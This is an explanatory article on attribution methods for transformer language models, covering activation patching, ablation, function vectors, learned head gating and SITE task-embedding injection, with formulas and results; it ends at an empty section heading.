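# Learned head selection and learned injection as attribution tools for language models

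## What does it mean to attribute a behaviour to parts of a language model?

An attribution is a claim about which parts of a language model are responsible for something it does, usually given as a score for each part. A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by engineers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation these weights carry out. Attribution is often an early step, because researchers need to know where in the model to look before they can explain how it turns "dog" into "chien".

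Researchers get such scores in two broad ways. The older way is to interfere with one part at a time and measure how the output changes. The newer way is to attach an adjustable number to every part of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed), tune all the numbers together by gradient descent until the model performs some task, and use the tuned numbers as scores. The newer way takes its vocabulary and most of its standards of evidence from the older one.

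### The transformer as a running sum

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The components of each layer are attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors that these components compute while the model processes an input are called activations.

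None of these components overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the accumulating total is the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is the model's hidden state there. Written out with every head as a separate term, the sum that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(m_k + \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_{k,j}\Big),$$

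where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $m_k$ is the output of the MLP in layer $k$, and $a_{k,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. At token position $i$, the head's output is

$$a_{k,j} = W_O \sum_{t\le i} A_{i,t}\, W_V\, h_{k-1,t}.$$

The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the hidden state at each position $t$ into a shorter vector. The head takes a weighted average of these vectors using the attention weights $A_{i,t}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output matrix $W_O$ then expands the result to full width so it can be added to the residual stream. Each head has its own value and output matrices, as well as query and key matrices that determine the attention weights. Since $W_O$ is linear, multiplying a head's activation by zero before or after $W_O$ has the same effect of removing only that head's term from the sum.

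After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. This last matrix is linear too, so every logit is itself a sum with one contribution per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show. (Normalisation steps complicate this, but for a fixed input they mostly rescale the terms.)

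The sum alone is not enough for attribution, because a head in layer 5 also changes the input of everything in layer 6 and above. If the head mainly supplies information to a later head, its own term in the sum may be tiny even though the behaviour fails without it. To detect such indirect effects, one has to change the head's activation and run the rest of the model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. It needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. A standard task has the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Replace the second "John" with "Alice" and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John any more. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*,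 describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the altered prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its stored value from the clean run.

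The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The indirect effect of a component is the change between the corrupted run and the patched run: the part of the prompt's influence that travels by way of that component. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

$$\text{restored fraction} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

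Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and patching a single head raises it to 1. The head restores $(1-0)/(4-0)$, or 25%, of the behaviour. Repeating the patched run for every head gives each one a score.

That 25% depends on the choice of measure. A logit difference of 4 means that "Mary" is about 55 times as likely as "John". If the two names share all the probability, "Mary" gets 98% in the clean run, 50% in the corrupted run and 73% in the patched run, so the same patch restores 48% of the lost probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, mainly because components add to logits, while probabilities respond exponentially to them. But the logit difference also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise looking at the two logits separately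 as well.

The score also depends, by design, on the prompt pair. For example, the model should continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that deal with the language. Patching does not reveal components that behave identically on both prompts. The score also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the subject's tokens with swapping in a similar subject. With noise, MLP effects peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height of the peak with the swap, which hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text.

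### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Ablation starts from the clean run and takes a component's contribution away. The variants differ in what goes in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which is a little more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, and so amounts to activation patching in reverse, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

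Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing a component's output with zeros or noise can push the model's activations outside their natural range, and a drop in performance may then be weak evidence of what the component normally does. Ablation can also improve performance, because some heads consistently make the right answer less likely.

Patching in tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while ablating tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B. If C needs both, patching in either one alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted. A search by patching in therefore misses A and B, while ablation finds each of them. If C needs only one of the two, ablating A changes nothing because B is still intact, but patching in either restores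 the output. A head can therefore restore a quarter of the behaviour when patched in even though ablating it has almost no effect, particularly where other heads perform the same function.

The head that restored 25% was sufficient only in a weak sense, because every other head was still working and the prompt was still an English sentence about giving something to somebody. A much harder test ablates everything outside a chosen set of components and checks whether the behaviour survives. Such a set, together with the connections among its members, is a circuit, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour under those conditions. In the rest of this discussion, components are sufficient if they produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when they are ablated.

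Patching in overstates the importance of late components relative to early ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which turns the combination into the answer. Patching in the neuron alone fully restores the behaviour because its stored activation already includes the head's contribution, so this result doesn't show that the head is unused.

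### Function vectors: scoring heads one at a time

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) published the best-known application of this scoring to whole tasks in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They studied in-context learning (ICL), in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the model answers "down". Some part of the model must carry the information that the task is to give antonyms, and they looked for the heads that do.

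For each task $t$ they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts with worked examples, giving a mean activation $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$. For the corrupted prompts they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, overwrote one head with its mean activation, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

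$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

This is the indirect effect again, with probability in place of the logit difference. Averaged over prompts and tasks, it ranks the heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept the top ten and added up their mean activations for a task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\,\in\,\text{top }10} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

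The result is a function vector, a kind of task vector. Adding a task vector to a model's hidden state makes the model perform a task.

To test it, they added $v_t$ at layer 9 of 28 while the model processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains the query but no worked examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average hidden state of the whole layer instead gave only 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered. On shuffled prompts the function vector raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%, and in the much larger Llama 2 (70B) it raised zero-shot accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. All these figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym 55.2% of the time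 with the vector and 1.5% without it.

This is good evidence that the ten heads' outputs are enough to trigger the task in an otherwise intact model, but it does not show that ICL relies on them. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this reliance by ablating heads in 12 models. They found that few-shot ICL depended mainly on function-vector heads, more so in the larger models.

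It is less certain how general the ranking is. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure to prompts that state the task as an instruction, and reports that these engage mostly different heads from prompts that give examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that the effects varied substantially. It is therefore safer to treat a list of "the heads for antonyms" as specific to the model and prompt format used to find them.

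### Why researchers turned to optimisation

Scoring components one at a time takes a separate pass through the model for each intervention, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. This is manageable for the 448 heads of GPT-J, but not for individual neuron activations. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion of these to test in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

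There is a shortcut that needs no learning. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates the effect of every patch from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. For an activation $a$ and an output measure $M$ such as the logit difference, the estimate is

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}},$$

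that is, the size of the change multiplied by how sensitive the output is to small changes of that kind. For patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the saving at about 30,000 times. The estimate assumes that the model responds in a straight line, which is reasonable for a single head's output and poor for a whole hidden state. Kramár and colleagues found that it can miss important components altogether, either where attention weights sit on a flat stretch of the softmax or where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They use it to draw up a shortlist, which they then check by real patching.

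Even a fast approximation to one-at-a-time scores doesn't capture how heads work together. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on the John-and-Mary task, scoring by logit difference. They detected only one of the three "name mover" heads that earlier, more laborious work had identified as copying the answer to the output. Testing combinations would address this directly, but 448 heads have $2^{448}$ possible subsets, a number with 135 digits. The choice of subset matters. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues patched randomly chosen heads from a ten-example prompt into a zero-shot one, and accuracy varied greatly depending on which heads were chosen.

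Patching also needs matched prompts, and for many tasks nobody can write them. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) gives two competition mathematics problems as examples, one about an infinite series of cosines and one about the complex roots of a quadratic equation. No template covers both, and it is unclear what a minimally different "corrupted" version of either would be. A model also solves such problems best by writing out many intermediate steps, so there is no single answer token at which to measure a logit difference.

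Optimisation avoids much of this. The researcher gives each head a continuous number instead of deciding whether it is in or out, and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to make the correct text more probable. The method needs examples with correct answers but no matched pairs, and it fits each head's number in the presence of all the others. Nam and colleagues report that fitting one number per head takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. However, an indirect effect is the measured result of a specified intervention, whereas a learned number is the value at which an optimiser stopped, and what can be inferred about the head from that value is a separate question.

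The methods fall into two families. Learned selection keeps or removes what the model already computes. Nam and colleagues multiply each head's output by a learned gate, a trained number between 0 and 1. Together, the gates form a learned mask. A gate at 0 is a zero ablation, so learned selection extends the experiments that break a behaviour. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies gates of the same design to errors that models make with high confidence.

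Learned injection extends the experiments that restore a behaviour, because it inserts a vector into the model's computation. Park and colleagues average each head's activation over prompts with examples and use the result as that head's task embedding. They then learn a head-selection coefficient that sets how far the embedding replaces the head's own activation on a zero-shot prompt. Other methods in this family train the injected vector itself, so it need not match anything the model has ever computed.

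## How do learned gates show which attention heads a task needs?

In the sum that builds up the residual stream, a learned gate $g$ multiplies each head's term, so that layer $k$ now adds

$$m_k + \sum_{j=1}^{H} g_{k,j}\, a_{k,j}.$$

When every gate is 1, the model behaves as before, and a gate at 0.5 halves its head's output. The loss that trains the gates combines the gated model's error in predicting the correct answers with a penalty that depends only on the gates and often grows with the number of heads left on. If a head stays on despite such a penalty, closing its gate would have raised the prediction error by more than it lowered the penalty.

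Each gate applies at every token position and on every prompt, so it reflects how useful a head is on average over the dataset. The gate may well close on a head that matters for only one prompt in a hundred.

### From pruning to attribution

The technique comes from pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, either 0 or 1, in two transformers: a translation model and BERT, an older Google model for analysing text. Removing a single head rarely made a difference. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, only 8 had a statistically significant effect on translation quality when removed individually, and in four of those cases quality improved.

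To remove many heads at once they needed an order of removal, and they took it from a derivative:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

By the chain rule, the quantity inside the bars is the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Apart from the sign, this is attribution patching with zero as the replacement activation. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, lowest scores first, without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. They measured the derivative but did not train the mask. A derivative taken while every head is on describes the effect of a small change to one head, and it can become inaccurate as other heads are removed.

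Training the gates deals with this, because gradient descent recomputes the derivatives as the set of gates changes. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained gates on an English–Russian translation model and closed 38 of its 48 encoder heads. This lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. The heads that stayed open longest tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

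Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights together with the gates. They froze only the decoder, the half that writes the translation, so that it could not learn the functions of the closed heads. The remaining encoder heads could still learn them. The result therefore shows that ten heads are enough after some retraining, which is weaker than showing that the original model relied on those ten. Freezing all of the model's weights avoids this problem. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) did this with BERT, training only a mask over its existing weights and a small classifier on top.

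### Making an on/off choice trainable

Gradient descent updates each parameter according to how the loss responds to a small change in it, but a switch that is either on or off can't change by a small amount. The obvious penalty, the number of heads left on (the $L_0$ norm), has the same problem because it jumps by 1 when a switch flips and is flat everywhere else. Researchers therefore train a smooth stand-in for the switch.

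The simplest is a sigmoid gate. The trained parameter is a logit $z$, which can be any real number, and the gate is

$$g = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g}\; g(1-g).$$

The factor $g(1-g)$ is 0.25 when $g = 0.5$ and about 0.02 when $g = 0.98$. Gates therefore change more slowly as they approach 0 or 1, and never reach either value. They can also settle at intermediate values, which makes attribution harder. A gate of 0.4 weakens a head without removing it, so the gated model doesn't show how the model behaves with the head intact or without it. Rounding the gate to 0 or 1 afterwards may change the behaviour.

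Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed the hard concrete distribution so that a gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still be trainable. The gate is random during training. At each step the method draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad g = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

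Training adjusts $\log\alpha$, which controls how strongly the gate tends towards being open. The temperature $\beta$ controls how closely the values cluster near 0 and 1. The constants $\gamma$ and $\zeta$, typically $-0.1$ and $1.1$, stretch the range of $s$ slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the clamp then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

With $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.2$ gives $s \approx 0.06$, which stretches to about $-0.03$ and is clamped to exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.5, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. Over many draws, the gate is 0 about 23% of the time, 1 about 23% of the time, and in between otherwise. Because the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on $\alpha$, the in-between draws carry a gradient back to $\log\alpha$.

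The chance that a gate is not zero has a closed form,

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right),$$

and adding this up over the heads gives the expected number of heads left on. That is a smooth replacement for the count, so the loss can include it directly. Voita and colleagues used this penalty and found that almost every gate finished fully open or fully closed, although nothing in the loss explicitly rewarded fully open ones. They credit the noise, which discourages the network from relying on middle values. Cao and colleagues improved the search by leaving the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raising it steadily over the next half and then holding it constant.

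Another route keeps the switch truly binary and approximates only its gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a trainable stand-in for a random choice among several options. With two options it becomes a sigmoid of a noisy logit, known as the Gumbel-sigmoid. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, attach one to every attention head:

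$$g = \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{z+\epsilon}{\tau}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise from the logistic distribution, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass, each head is fully on or fully off. The rounding step has no usable gradient, so the backward pass ignores it and uses the gradient of the sigmoid inside the brackets. This method is called the straight-through estimator. A head is on whenever $z + \epsilon > 0$, which happens with probability $\sigma(z)$ at any temperature. The temperature therefore affects only the gradient, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a low temperature makes the gradient less biased but noisier.

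The straight-through version always has some bias, which is why Louizos and colleagues preferred smooth gates. Jang and colleagues compared smooth samples with the straight-through version on images of handwritten digits. Smooth samples had a clearly lower test loss on one task with on/off variables (105.0 against 111.5) and a slightly lower one on another (58.5 against 59.3). But the straight-through version trains the gates under the conditions in which the researcher will later use them, with each head fully on or fully off.

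Whether the penalty discourages open or closed gates matters at least as much as the type of gate. Liu and Chu were looking for the heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat text from its prompt even when it is irrelevant. Their penalty increases with each head switched off, so heads stay on by default and the closed gates identify the heads behind the behavior. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads that at least half of the masks switched off, which were 2% to 4% of all heads. Across six models, appearing in the prompt raised a sentence's log-probability per token by an average of 2.02, and by 1.11 with these heads switched off. Switching off random sets of the same size left the increase at 2.01. Voita and colleagues used a penalty that increases with each head left on, so the open gates identify the heads the task needs.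 A head that makes no difference to the task would end up open under Liu and Chu's penalty and closed under that of Voita and colleagues.

### Causal head gating: one loss and three fits

A gate near 1 is therefore ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the head may do nothing for the task, in which case the loss never gave its gate a reason to move. Causal head gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, resolves this by fitting the gates under both penalties and comparing the results. It uses plain sigmoid gates without noise. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, with attention weights $A_{\ell,h}$ and value vectors $V_{\ell,h}$, the gated output is

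$$Z_{\ell,h} = G_{\ell,h}\cdot(A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h}),$$

which then passes through the output matrix as usual. The loss, over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ and correct continuations $y$, is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}).$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the gated model gives the correct text a high probability. In the second, the inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ turns each gate back into its logit. This term is linear in the logits, so it exerts the same small push on each one, upwards if $\lambda$ is positive and downwards if $\lambda$ is negative. Nam and colleagues call it an $L_1$ penalty, although it involves no absolute values, and they clip it to keep the task loss dominant. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, which reuses the method, the clipping range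 is $-4$ to $4$, so the push stops once a gate rises above 0.98 or falls below 0.02.

The fitting has three stages:

1. With $\lambda = 0$, the gates adapt to the task alone.
2. Starting from those gates, a fit with $\lambda > 0$ pushes towards 1 and gives the matrix $G^+$.
3. Starting again from the gates of stage 1, a fit with $\lambda < 0$ pushes towards 0 and gives the matrix $G^-$.

The two fits share a first stage because different sets of heads may perform a task about equally well. Fits from unrelated starting points could settle on different sets, and the gap between $G^+$ and $G^-$ would then be partly due to chance. The computation is modest. The example settings in the software documentation, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, use ten masks, with 500 updates for the unpenalised stage and 500 for a penalised one.

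The size of $\lambda$ determines how useful a head must be to survive stage 3. Let $b$ be the rate at which the task loss falls as a head's gate opens, and for simplicity treat $b$ and all other gates as fixed. The net upward push on the head's logit is then

$$b\,g(1-g) - |\lambda|.$$

Since $g(1-g)$ is never more than 1/4, the net push on the gate of a head with $b < 4|\lambda|$ is downward at every gate value, so the gate closes. For a more useful head, the two forces balance at a gate value above one half, and a gate that starts high stays high. But if stage 1 left that head's gate close to 0, where $g(1-g)$ is tiny, the penalty is the stronger force and the gate stays closed. A high value in $G^-$ means that the head is more useful than a threshold the researcher chose, given the other heads that happened to be on.

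### Two gates, three roles

Each head now has two gate values, and the roles follow from what the task loss does to each of them. If a head helps, closing its gate raises the loss, so the gate stays high even under pressure to close. If it harms, the gate stays low even under pressure to open. If it makes no difference, the penalty is the only force on the gate, which goes to 1 in one fit and to 0 in the other. Nam and colleagues call these heads facilitating, interfering and irrelevant, and score each role from 0 to 1. Some made-up values show how the scores work:

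| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the task | 0.97 | 0.93 | **0.93** | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Harms the task | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.94** | 0.06 |
| Makes no difference | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.90** |

The paper gives two formulas for irrelevance. Its table of roles has $G^+(1-G^-)$, as above, while the running text has $G^-(1-G^+)$. Only the table's version fits the definition. The text's version would give the head in the last row, which is clearly irrelevant, an irrelevance score of only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025.

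The formula in the text does measure something, namely the one combination that has no role: a gate that closes under pressure to open and opens under pressure to close. It is also exactly the amount by which the three scores overshoot 1:

$$G^- + (1-G^+) + G^+(1-G^-) = 1 + G^-(1-G^+).$$

As long as that combination is rare, the three scores can be read almost as shares of a whole. Nam and colleagues mention rare divergences between the two fits, presumably of this kind, and suggest that they reflect more complicated interactions among heads.

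Anyone who applies the method should also check the software's labels. The PyPI documentation reasonably calls $G^-$ the "necessary" mask and $G^+$ the "sufficient" one, but its table of roles swaps the published definitions of interfering and irrelevant heads. It lists interfering heads as low in $G^-$ and high in $G^+$, and irrelevant heads as low in both, so a user who followed it would mistake harmless heads for harmful ones. The rule in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* has the same swap, but the paper's intervention pools the two roles and so does not depend on it. Both sources also describe a positive penalty as closing gates, whereas a positive $\lambda$ opens them in the original loss.

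### Do the roles predict the effect of ablation?

If the taxonomy is right, ablating facilitating heads should lower performance, ablating interfering heads should raise it, and ablating irrelevant heads should have no effect. Nam and colleagues tested this on four of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including the 3-billion-parameter model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. The tasks were mathematics problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and multiple-choice commonsense questions. For each combination of model and dataset, they fitted the gates with ten random seeds.

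For each role, they ranked the heads by score and worked down the ranking. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, they compared the log-probability of the correct text when the chosen heads were fully on and when they were fully off. As predicted, removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads barely changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left.

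The test is fairly easy to pass. The gates were fitted to optimise the same log-probability, also by scaling heads towards zero, and the heads were ablated with the fitted gates in place rather than in the original model. The test confirms that the fitting optimised the loss as intended and that the ranking is informative beyond a simple yes or no. It gives less reason to think that another kind of ablation, such as replacing outputs with their averages, would produce the same ranking. Activation patching is a more independent check, and Nam and colleagues found that heads with high patching scores also tend to score high on facilitation.

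### How many heads does a task use?

Counting a head as having a role when its score is at least 0.5, Nam and colleagues report these shares:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

The last column covers the remaining heads, which are interfering heads and any head whose scores all fall below 0.5. The overall pattern hardly varied between models. For a given task and score, the correlation between any two models averaged 99.2% and never fell below 94.9%. Since the models have different numbers of heads, this similarity is in how many heads play each role and doesn't show whether particular heads correspond. Even within one model, a head's role can change with the random seed.

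For syntax and common sense, the model can do without roughly two heads in three. Nam and colleagues take the higher share of facilitating heads for mathematics as a sign that multi-step reasoning draws on more of the network. That is plausible, but a worked solution also contains English prose, arithmetic and mathematical typesetting, and a head that helps with any of these counts as facilitating. Length may also contribute, because the loss as written sums log-probabilities over tokens. A long solution therefore weighs more heavily against a fixed $\lambda$ than a short answer does, and heads with a small benefit per token can clear the threshold. Averaging over tokens, as the implementation in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* does, would largely remove this effect.

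The percentages also depend on the gate's comparison between a head's normal output and an output of zero. A head counts as irrelevant if both serve the task equally well, given the heads that remain on. If two heads do the same work, the downward fit may keep one and close the other, which then counts as irrelevant even though it could have done the task.

Nam and colleagues state that their method identifies heads that matter but doesn't explain why they matter or what they compute. In their example, an antonym task with ten worked examples in the prompt, the model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites and also produce the opposite of the query word. Heads involved in either step receive high facilitation scores, and the scores don't distinguish between them. A contrastive version of the method, which trains a mask to keep one form of a task and lose another, can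 partly separate such steps, but it still locates heads without explaining how they work. They recommend using gating for exploration, with several fits per task, alongside patching experiments that test a specific hypothesis about what a head does.

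## How does learning where to inject a task representation select heads?

Fitting gates shows which heads a model doesn't need for a task it already performs. Learned injection instead starts with a model that fails because a bare query such as "up:" doesn't specify whether to continue with an antonym, a French translation or a capital letter. The method takes head activations from prompts with worked examples and writes them into the run on the bare query. The optimiser learns which heads to overwrite.

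Unlike a function vector, which enters the model at a single layer, each stored activation returns to the head it came from.

### Blending each head with its task embedding

Park and colleagues posted their method in July 2025 as "Soft Injection" and later renamed it SITE. They first build 50 prompts for a task, each with ten worked examples and a query. They then average each head's last-token activation over these prompts to get that head's task embedding $t$. Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each task has 1,024 embeddings, each 128 numbers long. Since the prompts differ in their queries and examples, the average mostly keeps what they share, including the task.

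The model then processes a zero-shot prompt, and each head's own activation $o$ at the last token becomes

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the head-selection coefficient. If activations had only two numbers, with $o = (2, -1)$, $t = (0, 3)$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, the result would be $(0.5,\ 2)$. At $\alpha = 0$ the head keeps its own activation. At $\alpha = 1$ the operation is activation patching with an averaged activation. If $t$ were zero, the formula would reduce to a gate of $1-\alpha$, so the basic difference from gating is what takes the place of the head's output.

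Training fits all 1,024 coefficients at once:

1. Every coefficient starts at 0.5, the sigmoid of a logit of zero.
2. The model processes a zero-shot prompt with all the blends in place.
3. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, as in causal head gating. Its gradient updates the coefficients' logits, while the weights and task embeddings stay fixed.
4. After 400 such updates, Park and colleagues keep the coefficients with the lowest loss on held-out examples, which they check every 50 updates.

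Unlike causal head gating, SITE has no penalty on the coefficients. Nothing in the loss favours a small selection, and about half the coefficients end up above 0.5.

The gradient has a familiar form. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = (t - o)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o'}.$$

This is attribution patching with the loss as the output measure, the task embedding as the clean activation and the head's own activation as the corrupted one. As with trained gates, SITE recomputes the product at every update, with all other heads at their current blends. The activation $o$ also changes, because injections in lower layers alter the hidden state that a head in layer 20, for example, receives.

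SITE injects once, at the last token of the prompt, whereas a gate acts at every position. The injection can still affect a whole answer, because the tokens generated afterwards attend to the altered position.

### How well does the model perform with the injection?

Park and colleagues tested SITE on 57 short tasks from the function-vector work, such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or picking the only adjective from a list. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 9.9% with zero-shot prompts, 76.8% with ten examples in the prompt and 90.0% with SITE. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the model's weights, reached 86.8% with about 3.4 million trained parameters, compared with 1,024 for SITE.

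SITE also beat LoRA on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. It scored slightly lower than LoRA on two harder benchmarks, with 38.8% on MMLU-Pro's exam questions and 58.0% on Big-Bench Hard's reasoning tasks. Across 12 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, it consistently outperformed few-shot prompting and earlier injection methods.

Some of the gain comes from getting the model to answer in the expected form. The scoring compares the first tokens of the output with the expected answer. On ANLI, the model scored 0.0% from zero-shot prompts, although guessing among the three labels would get about a third right, so it was evidently not answering with the labels. SITE raised the score to 47.3%. A head can get a high coefficient by making the model answer with one of the labels, even if it doesn't help the model choose the right one.

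An outside test gave SITE a smaller advantage. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, ran it on 12 classification benchmarks as a baseline for their own method. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot prompt | LoRA | SITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
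| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 61.0 | 68.5 | 62.8 | 69.4 |

These models already do well without examples, which leaves less to gain than on the 57 short tasks. Even so, SITE roughly matches few-shot prompting here or falls short of it, whereas Park and colleagues found a 13-point lead. Results also varied between runs. On a benchmark that involves sorting questions by type, the smallest model's accuracy with SITE varied by ±14 points over five runs.

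Woo and colleagues found that SITE's benefit for longer outputs depended on the task and model. On school mathematics problems, it raised Llama 3.2 3B from 51% to about 69%, close to the 70% the model reached with many examples in the prompt. It did nothing for Gemma 2 27B on the same problems, where examples added about eight points. On news summaries, Llama's score for overlap with reference texts stayed at 17 with SITE, compared with 22 to 26 with examples. One change at the end of the prompt may be enough to set up a short answer but not to shape a whole summary, though these results don't isolate the cause.

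### Drawing sets of heads at random

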